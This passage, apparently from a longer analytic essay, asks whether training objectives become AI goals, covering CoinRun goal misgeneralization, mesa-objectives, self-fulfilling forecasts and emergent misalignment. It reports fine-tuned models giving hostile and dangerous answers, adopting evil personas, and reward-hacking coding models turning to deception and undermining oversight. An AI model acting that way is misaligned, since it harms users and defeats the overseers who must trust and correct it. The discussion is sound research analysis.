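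A base model has no obvious counterpart to the steering subsystem until post-training or a prompt supplies some direction. Its probabilities depend only on its parameters and the text it receives. If the text describes a sailor who has gone weeks without salt, the model may give "salt" a higher probability as the next thing he asks for. Here the change in text changes the model's prediction. The injected rats still predicted the same taste after the same lever, but their bodies now made them want it.

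## Whether a system comes to want what it was trained on

The third step of the argument, from a shared objective to shared goals, assumes that a training objective becomes the goal of the system it trains. Next-word loss is a poor test of this assumption because it does not rank outcomes in the world. Reinforcement learning is a fairer test. A program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Engineers usually reward the agent for something they want it to achieve, so if training objectives ever become goals, it should happen in reinforcement learning.

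### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it from screen pixels. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

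The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In the training levels, running right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor either, and running right was probably easier to learn.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference is probably due to the agent being better at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong's company was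 presenting its own remedy, so he had an interest in the ordinary agent doing badly, but other researchers have found the same behaviour.

The most useful results for step 3 come from experiments that changed the training levels but kept the reward the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These agents were rewarded for the same thing as the ones that ran past the coin, but they learned a different goal.

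A defender of step 3 could reply that the agents did not share an objective, because an objective includes the situations in which a system is trained. By that definition, brains and language models don't share one either, since a child hears speech from people who are feeding, teasing or scolding her, while a language model is trained on text.

Langosco and colleagues also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and in a test on 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned from the same reward to track different things, neither of which was the coin.

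Running right through unfamiliar levels and around obstacles shows persistence and flexibility, which are the rough tests of a goal. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares how likely a path is to be produced by an agent pursuing a target and by a device following fixed reactions. In a small grid, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For a memorised route with random moves elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. They constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation becomes impractical in larger environments, so the test supports their definition more than it supports any claim about CoinRun.

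### How training history shapes learned goals

Agents can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned points for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The language model that fetched a useless key in a maze behaved similarly.

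*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports tests on related games, including one in which a mouse finds cheese in a corner. In levels where the true goal and a substitute goal required different actions, agents that failed to pursue the true goal could still pursue the substitute competently, even though training never used the substitute as a reward.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned a single target, such as a red cross, and 96 learned one target and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

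The training reward did not specify what an agent should do when it had a choice, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[score(B) − score(A)])

If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences, which nobody had rewarded.

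Agents kept some attraction to features of their first target after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, agents came to value it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second target. Agents trained on the same two objectives in a different order could therefore end up with significantly different preferences.

The goal a system acquires also depends on the details of the system. Brown and Young's agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find a yellow line, and when they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour and chose the gem 89% of the time. Both studies used small networks in toy mazes, so they are weak evidence about which goals a large language model would acquire, but they do show that it is hard to infer a system's goals from its reward.

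### Base objectives and learned objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this problem two years before the CoinRun experiment. The base objective is what training uses to select a system. The trained system may also have its own objective, which it uses to select its outputs. The paper calls this a mesa-objective, though "learned objective" is a plainer name. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door.

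A system need not have a learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term only for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans to find ones that score well on an objective represented inside them. A bottle cap does no such search, although its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in a bottle. They make the same point about image classifiers, which generally do not optimise anything even though training optimises them for low error.

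Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate a learned objective in this strict sense, since the CoinRun agent might run right without any internal search. The agent did have a goal in the behavioural sense used here. A base model could have neither a learned objective nor a behavioural goal, in which case its low loss would only reflect how training shaped it.

### The analogy with evolution

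Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example. Roughly, natural selection favours organisms that pass on more copies of their genes, including through relatives. Selection produced people who want food, sex and status, and who mostly don't care how common their genes become. For most of human history, wanting sex often led to children. Contraception separates the two, as moving the coin separated it from the end of the level, and many people still want sex without wanting children.

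The paper itself warns that this analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. Quintin Pope criticizes such arguments more broadly in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He mainly disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did compared with other animals. He argues that evolution worked in an unusual way, in which animals learn a great deal during their lives, nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection then slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that his account of evolutionary history is misleading.

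Pope's distinction between evolution and learning matters for goals as well. Gradient descent adjusts a model's individual parameters, whereas evolution only shapes the genes that build a brain, including the innate circuits that Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. The person then learns from experience. Training a model may therefore resemble a single lifetime more than evolution. Within a lifetime, people tend to want the sorts of things their brains reward, such as food and company, so the match between objective and goal looks much closer than it does for evolution.

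This is a good reason not to use evolution to estimate how often AI systems will acquire unintended goals. It is a weaker defense of step 3, which requires a shared objective to produce shared goals, because in Byrnes's example the same kind of selection produced both squirrels that bury nuts and people who seek status. But "fitness" is a biologist's summary of which genes spread, and it changes with the environment and the competition. CoinRun is better evidence because the researchers wrote the reward and could vary the levels.

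### What a reward does to an agent

Even within a lifetime, wanting the things that bring reward is different from wanting reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner makes this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his example, someone eats pizza with friends and the taste releases reward in the brain. The reward reinforces the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to want pizza and company.

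The mathematics of a simple reinforcement learning method makes the point more precisely. After the agent takes action a in situation s, its parameters change by

α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the agent gave to that action, ∇ gives the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The reward determines how strongly the action is reinforced, but the agent need not receive it as an input or represent it.

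Turner says that a similar lesson applies to losses. For a base model, the change after each word of text is

α × ∇ log p(word | preceding words)

This is the same rule with a reward of 1 and with the "action" taken from the text. The formula gives the model no information that a loss exists, let alone that it should care about one.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete the task without reward. He argues that training for high reward does not specifically favour such agents, because it equally favours agents that pursue anything else that coincides with reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded for collecting rubbish and always does so in a blue room, the reward coincides with the rubbish being gone and with the walls being blue.

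In an answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objects that the same training method can produce a system that does pursue reward. In his example, a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose the left lever, and if the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps choosing left until further training changes it. A network with memory, which receives its past rewards as input and has trained through many such switches, changes levers after about five failures, even though its parameters are now frozen.

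Gwern is right that the training method alone does not prevent a system from tracking reward. But his example doesn't show whether the agent is a reward optimiser or wants to complete its task, because the task is to choose the lever that gives reward. He also notes that a one-line rule could replace the network: stay with the current lever while recent rewards are high enough, otherwise switch. Another reply on the same page points out that Turner's argument covers only methods in which the agent doesn't predict the results of its actions. An agent that plans by estimating future reward would be much more likely to pursue it.

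Turner had assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. He has since conceded that a language model has already read about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning might strengthen a tendency to seek them. He now treats this as a question for experiments. His argument therefore allows that a system could want its own reward, but the fact that it was trained with one is not enough evidence that it does.

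### A forecast that causes a bank run

A system trained to predict might still seem to be a special case, since perhaps it at least wants to predict well. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, explored where that could lead in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story from his series *Partial Agency* (2019). In the story, a company builds a machine to make the most accurate forecasts possible, and people start to act on them. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes one passage: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise."

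A bank run works this way, because customers who expect one rush to withdraw their money. Suppose that a forecast of 0.95 makes a run 95% likely and a forecast of 0.30 makes it 30% likely. Both forecasts are accurate, since each matches the probability it brings about. Their expected losses are

forecast of 0.95: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199 nats

forecast of 0.30: −0.30 ln 0.30 − 0.70 ln 0.70 = 0.611 nats

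A system that chose its outputs to lower its own loss would forecast the bank run, even with no aim of harming banks. If a forecast of 0.01 could make a run only 1% likely, the expected loss would be just 0.056 nats, and the system would give that forecast instead. Its loss is lower when the event is easy to predict, whether or not the event is good for anyone.

Training on a fixed body of text does not reward such influence, as the comparison with active inference showed. If the records show a run in 30% of similar cases, announcing one with 95% confidence does not change what happened in the other 70%.

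| Forecast | Loss if the forecast changes the event (nats) | Loss on a fixed record with runs in 30% of cases (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 2.112 |
| 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 1.389 |

On the fixed record, 0.30 is the best possible forecast, which protects against a drift towards 0.95. That protection can lapse once a system's forecasts influence the events that later train it, for example if developers publish its forecasts and retrain it on what happens next. How far it lapses depends on the learning method. Ordinary prediction training raises the forecast after a run and lowers it after a quiet day. At 0.30 these changes cancel on average, so training does not steadily push the forecast towards 0.95, even though the loss would be lower there. Reinforcement learning that rewards low loss is riskier, because an agent that sometimes tries 0.95 and sometimes 0.30 will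 score better with 0.95, and training will make that forecast more common. Developers could unintentionally have a similar effect by keeping whichever version has the lowest loss in public use.

Real forecasts do change events. *Real-Life Examples* describes a 2014 projection that Ebola might reach 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop it. The projection helped bring about the international response that prevented this. It also quotes a mathematical result about election polls. At least one forecast can always be published that will come true and leave the winner unchanged, but there can be another that would also come true and would make the other candidate win. Because accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them, King and Mertens argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a true prediction is not always faultless.

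### Wanting to predict well

The bank run also shows that "wanting to predict well" is ambiguous. A system that wanted accurate forecasts would have no reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.30, but one that wanted a low loss would. A third system could have no goal and simply output its best estimate. On a fixed text, all three could give the same probabilities and so get the same loss. Training could not distinguish them, just as the CoinRun reward could not distinguish seeking the coin from running right.

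So training a predictor without rewarding influence does not guarantee that it will never try to influence anything. In Demski's fictional story, part of the machine thinks strategically and sometimes distorts its outputs for its own purposes, but the learning process keeps it because it is useful overall. Hubinger and colleagues would call this a difference between the base objective and a learned one. Nothing suggests that next-word training normally produces such a part. A lookup table with two entries was enough to reach the lowest possible loss on corpus A.

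An experimenter could check whether a predictor steers conversations towards predictable text, and also whether it looks up more information before answering when it has the option. A language model might also acquire goals from later fine-tuning or from the human characters in its training text, but those goals need not include predicting well. Likewise, a person whose brain learned English from its prediction errors need not care whether she can guess the end of someone else's sentence.

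## Language models trained on insecure code

The CoinRun experiments kept an agent's reward the same and changed its training levels. In a 2025 paper later published in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on a language model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of code with security flaws. The objective was still to predict the next word. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

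### The dataset and its controls

In each of the dataset's 6,000 examples, a user asks for ordinary Python code and the assistant supplies code with a vulnerability. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the example of code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. No comment mentions the flaw, and nothing in the text expresses a wish to harm anyone.

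Betley and colleagues then asked the model open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it was harmless and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. The 6% figure is less affected by how the questions were selected, though the 20% figure is better known. Drake and Eberstadt report a rate of about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When training on narrow data leads to misaligned answers on unrelated topics, researchers call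 it emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary code | Flawed code, without a warning | About 20% (GPT-4o, eight questions) |
| Secure code | The same ordinary code | Safe code | No broad misalignment |
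| Class request | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same flawed code | No broad misalignment |

The secure-code control shows that training on code does not by itself cause the change. The class-request control is more informative because its answers are identical to those in the insecure dataset. When fine-tuning counts the loss only on the assistant's answers, as in Drake and Eberstadt's own experiments, the model has the same words to predict in both datasets, but the requests before them differ. So neither the objective nor the flawed code can explain why one model became hostile and the other did not.

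Later work has found limits to this control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the class requests and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training data by adding a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The same rewording produced only 0.3% in GPT-4o. Nadaf found that the class requests did not reduce misalignment in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, where the insecure-code versions gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the class-request versions gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The original contrast is clear in GPT-4o but does not hold in every language model.

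### Why the request makes a difference

One explanation is that unrequested flaws are evidence about whoever is writing. In an invented example, a model treats the assistant as careful with probability 0.99 and malicious with probability 0.01. A careful assistant would write flawed code unasked 5% of the time, and a malicious one 80% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.80/0.05 = 16:

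odds after n flawed answers = (0.01/0.99) × 16ⁿ

The probability of malice is 14% after one such answer, 72% after two, and 98% after three. If the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, say 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1, so the probability stays at 1% however many examples follow.

An experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea, although gradient descent does not literally carry out the calculation. The researchers added to every training example an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil. When they removed the instruction after training, the models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flawed code less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They think the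 class requests work the same way.

Emergent misalignment has also appeared in models trained on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This complicates the explanation that the model infers malice from its training data, because such tastes are hardly evidence of malice. They might be evidence of a contrarian character, and people who enjoy being contrary in one area may be contrary in others.

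### How small a change is enough

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset again had 6,000 examples. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice caused none. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it does not depend on undoing a trained habit of refusing.

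Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. Dubiński and colleagues found that such mixtures can hide the effect. When they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the model was instructed to format its answers as Python strings. With the same instruction, it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

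The change to the model's parameters can also be small. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table of parameters, the simplest such correction has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by applying a correction of this simplest type to a single table, and that they also produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

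A smaller change to a model's parameters can have a larger effect on its behavior. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, on the insecure code in two ways, using the same data and loss. Low-rank adaptation, the smaller change, made 3.4% of its answers misaligned, while adjusting all the parameters made only 0.3% misaligned. They suggest that the smaller change lacks the capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so adopting a generally bad character is a convenient shortcut. Their evidence comes from one family of models, and adjusting all the parameters on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment. Still, the result shows that the training method is another reason models with the same objective can behave differently.

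Some models change their behaviour without further training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, placed eight examples of harmful advice in the prompt. One of Google's Gemini models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt presented the examples as an assistant's earlier behaviour, but very rarely when it presented the same text as documents to consult. Several other models showed no such difference.

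### Features that resemble characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They had trained it on activity produced by the kind of text GPT-4o first learned to predict. They then searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers.

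The most influential feature was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made their answers less harmful. These interventions show that the feature helps cause the behaviour. Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm, particularly sarcastic bad advice.

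Nadaf looked for a similar structure before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, so any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. In four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, these differences lay in largely the same few of the model's 5,120 dimensions. When Nadaf removed those dimensions throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random dimensions made no difference. However, removing the shared dimensions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so part of the benefit may be that the model learned less.

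Such features could come from the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that matched the features behind misalignment in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These matches do not prove that the features came from such stories, but representing villainy would help a model predict a villain's next line.

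### New goals or a new character

A model that gives hostile answers on many subjects might have acquired the goal of causing harm, or it might be writing the lines of a hostile character. The breadth of the behaviour is some evidence for a goal. The model produces harmful advice in several forms, and it is not copying its training examples, since nothing in the insecure code praises dictators or recommends crimes.

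The results on triggers, however, are evidence against a goal of hurting people. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, none of the model's answers were misaligned. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. A goal should hold across varied circumstances, but this behaviour depends on whether the user mentions fishing, which should not matter to a system that aims to hurt people.

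The models' descriptions of themselves are also inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The insecure-code version always chose the aligned description, although it answered 65% of the test questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts. When shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely answer only 14% of the time.

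The self-descriptions do not rule out a harmful goal, because an agent could have one and lie about it. But the version trained on bad financial advice admitted to being misaligned, and it is hard to see why that training would produce a model that admits to a harmful goal while training on insecure code would produce one that hides it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training on code strengthened the traits behind harmful answers without much affecting those behind self-description. This explanation fits a loose set of habits better than a single goal.

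A change in the character the model plays is therefore the better explanation of the existing results, although most of them come from single answers to questions. A stronger test for a goal would be to give the insecure-code model tools and a long task, block one way of doing harm, and see whether it looked for another. A model playing a villain might pass this test, because villains in stories persist. The character would then have a goal in the behavioural sense, and could cause the same harm even if we called it a role.

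Both readings count against inferring shared goals from a shared objective. The earlier example with two corpora showed that predictors with the same objective can complete the same phrase differently. The insecure-code experiment shows that a difference in training text can also affect a model's responses on subjects the text never mentions.

### Whether neural fit would register the change

If neural fit revealed anything about goals, it should change when a model's apparent goals change. The nearest evidence concerns instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and suitable responses. A 2023 study by Aw and colleagues, which Hadidi and colleagues cite, found that instruction tuning improved both neural fit and the models' use of world knowledge. But the study used shuffled splits, the method that inflated scores in the 2021 comparison. The inflation varies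 between models, as Hadidi and colleagues point out, so it can create or distort a difference between a model and its tuned version. The reported gain in neural fit needs to be tested again with whole passages held out. Even if it were confirmed, it would be easier to attribute to better use of world knowledge than to a change in goals.

Model size also affects neural fit. *Scale matters* compares how well language models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters fit electrode recordings of people listening to a 30-minute story. Larger models generally fitted better, though one reviewer thought the results might show a decline beyond 13 billion parameters. Another reviewer noted that fMRI studies had already reported similar trends, including one by Gao and colleagues in *Nature Computational Science* (2025). The trend in the electrode data largely held when the researchers reduced the number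 of features taken from each model, unlike the trend that AlKhamissi and colleagues examined. If size alone can improve neural fit, a difference in fit between two models is not a sign that they have different goals.

Neural fit can also miss a large change in behaviour. An encoding model's prediction has the form b + w · x, where x is the language model's activity, w the regression weights and b a constant. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by adding a fixed vector v to its activity at one layer. The prediction from that layer becomes

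b + w · (x + v) = (b + w · v) + w · x

The extra term w · v is the same for every word, so refitting the regression lowers its constant by w · v and leaves the predictions unchanged. This holds whenever each measurement uses one word's activity or an average over several words. At the altered layer, a model that recommends crimes and a model that does not would have identical neural fit.

The result applies only to that layer, because later layers transform the added vector in more complicated ways and fine-tuning does more than add a constant. It still shows why neural fit is poorly suited to detecting a change of character. Neural fit depends on how a model's activity varies from word to word, and a change of character may shift that activity by nearly the same amount at every word.

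Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model, each on a different dataset from the original experiment: the insecure code, the secure code or the class requests. They would then fit each copy to the same brain recordings, with whole stories held out. The insecure and class-request copies would have learned the same code, so the code could not explain a difference between them. Researchers would also need to check that both copies still predicted ordinary text equally well. A null result would need careful interpretation, because a podcast transcript might not bring out the hostile character. Liu and colleagues found that whether a model turns hostile can depend on whether text appears as an assistant's behaviour or as a document.

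### Rewards after prediction

Fine-tuning on insecure code changes the training text but keeps the objective of predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning replaces that objective with one based on a grader's scores for answers the model writes itself.

Wang and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment also arises when a model is trained by reward. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded insecure code and inaccurate answers about health, law and car maintenance. The models gave more misaligned answers as training went on, although the grader never rewarded ill will. In their written reasoning, some adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona. A reward of one number per answer carries much less information than 6,000 written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspect that it activates a character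 the model can already represent.

The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, but a lack of safety training did not strengthen it when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on written examples. The paper suggests that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it writes itself. The same reward can then affect two models differently, depending on how each behaved before training.

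Researchers also rewarded models for cheating on real coding problems. This increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight, but a developer who relied on the standard questions would have missed the change because the models' answers to them did not become misaligned.

Companies also use reinforcement learning on the systems they sell. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, part of this training rewards answers that a program can check, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has added instructions like those of Tan and colleagues to this training, to stop a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks from becoming misaligned more generally. Dubiński and colleagues warn that such instructions can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, although in some of their tests the problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers or from written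 reasoning.

For systems deployed in 2026, next-word prediction is therefore only the first of several training objectives. Even if the brain's language network also learned by predicting words, it would share only that first objective, not the rewards that came later. A claim about what a deployed system pursues has to take account of those rewards, the training examples and the order in which the system was trained on them.

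## Whether predicting human text passes on human goals

People wrote nearly all of a language model's training text, and most of them had a goal in writing it, such as selling a product or winning an argument. To predict their words well, a model has to account for those goals, and a model that continues their text may act as they would. If so, language models could inherit human goals from the data, whatever the training objective contributes.

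### Inferring the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why prediction requires information about goals. In his simplified picture, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and chooses words to do it. A language model sees only the words, but it can predict them better by working out what kind of person is writing:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(writer | text) × p(next word | writer, text)

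The sum runs over possible kinds of writer, who differ in what they believe and want. As the text grows, some kinds become more likely than others.

Andreas tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believed one set of statements, A, a third believed another set, B, and the rest believed both. Each article was a list of ten statements by one writer. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe could then identify the type of writer from the network's activity at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for A-type articles, it produced text like an A-type writer's 89% of the time.

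The 98% is probably close to the best possible score. Suppose that A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and that each token is one statement. An author who believes everything then has a 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, chance of writing five statements in a row from the same set, which makes them look just like a believer in A or B. This happens in a third of 1/16, or about 2%, of all articles, so even a perfect reasoner would misidentify about that share of authors.

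Andreas also collects evidence from models of real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a reviewer liked the product. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote a favourable or a hostile review. Lin and colleagues asked language models questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away answers, so the difference came from the kind of writer each one suggested.

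Andreas does not conclude that a language model shares its writers' goals. The encyclopedia network as a whole has no consistent view, because it may write as a believer in A one moment and a believer in B the next. He suggests that an agent's desires should be largely independent of what it has observed but closely related to what it does. The desires that a base model represents do not meet the first condition, because the model infers them from the preceding text and they change when that text does.

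The same gap arises in research on value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the result as a representation of a person's values, and separately assumes that the system aims to fulfil them. The representation can also be wrong. A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and think the can contains it.

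### Millidge's account of human values

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, argues in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that human values are largely concepts learned through language. He warns that much of this idea is speculative. In his account, the cortex learns a model of the world by predicting its input, and its language areas learn in much the same way as a language model. People constantly talk about what is fair, kind or shameful, so anyone who learns to predict their talk will form clear concepts of these things. Rewards such as praise then become attached to the concepts, and people come to value fairness or kindness for its own sake.

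Millidge thinks bodily rewards guide people strongly when they are hungry or in danger, but give little direction once those needs are met. People then ask what they should do, and get most of the answer from their culture. This helps explain why a conversation or a book can change someone's values. It may also explain why political opinions with no logical connection tend to go together. If a person approves of one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned alongside another, she comes to associate the two, and some of her approval spreads to the second.

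If this is right, human text contains most of what makes human values distinctive, and a model trained on it should acquire the same concepts. Millidge thought that GPT-4 already had a sophisticated grasp of these concepts. He disagrees here with Byrnes, who looks for the origin of human values in the brain's innate reward circuits. Millidge thinks developers can leave those circuits out of an AI system, and that the system could then live up to the values people profess more consistently than people do. Quintin Pope, the critic of the evolution analogy, is also optimistic. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he disputes AI safety researcher Yudkowsky's view that aligning AI with human values is extremely difficult.

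However, in Millidge's account, prediction alone is not enough to pass on human goals. Until reward acts on a value concept, the concept is positive or negative only through its statistical associations with other words. He therefore treats learning the concepts and coming to pursue them as separate problems for AI developers. He expects the first to be solved as models improve, and considers the second the most uncertain part of his proposal.

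As evidence that reward can attach to a learned concept, he notes that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. Probably no one had rated such songs during training, so he infers that the model had generalised from a broad political concept. He had not seen the training data, which OpenAI keeps confidential. Even if he is right, this broad disposition came from ratings as well as text, so the example doesn't show that predicting the text would have been enough to produce it.

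### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky doubts that learning to predict people makes a system resemble them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that reads the product first would have to factorise it to predict the primes. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to manage this, but the example shows that the training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond what the writer needed. Because the model's task is different from a human's and harder, he would be surprised if the model ended up thinking as humans do.

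He compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can reproduce that person's mistakes without being equally prone to them. Suppose a writer misspells "definitely" one time in five because she is unsure of the spelling. Text sampled from a good predictor will contain the error just as often, but because the predictor has learned her habits. Similarly, a model could produce text that expresses a goal without having that goal. It can write the plea of a prisoner who begs for his life because he wants to live, but write it because those words are likely to come next.

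Readers of the essay mostly accepted that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. One objected that the argument supports a claim about the models' training task, but not the title's stronger claim about what the models are. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that, at the level where an AI system predicts the next token, a person also predicts the next piece of sensory data. Calling a system a predictor therefore doesn't settle whether it has goals.

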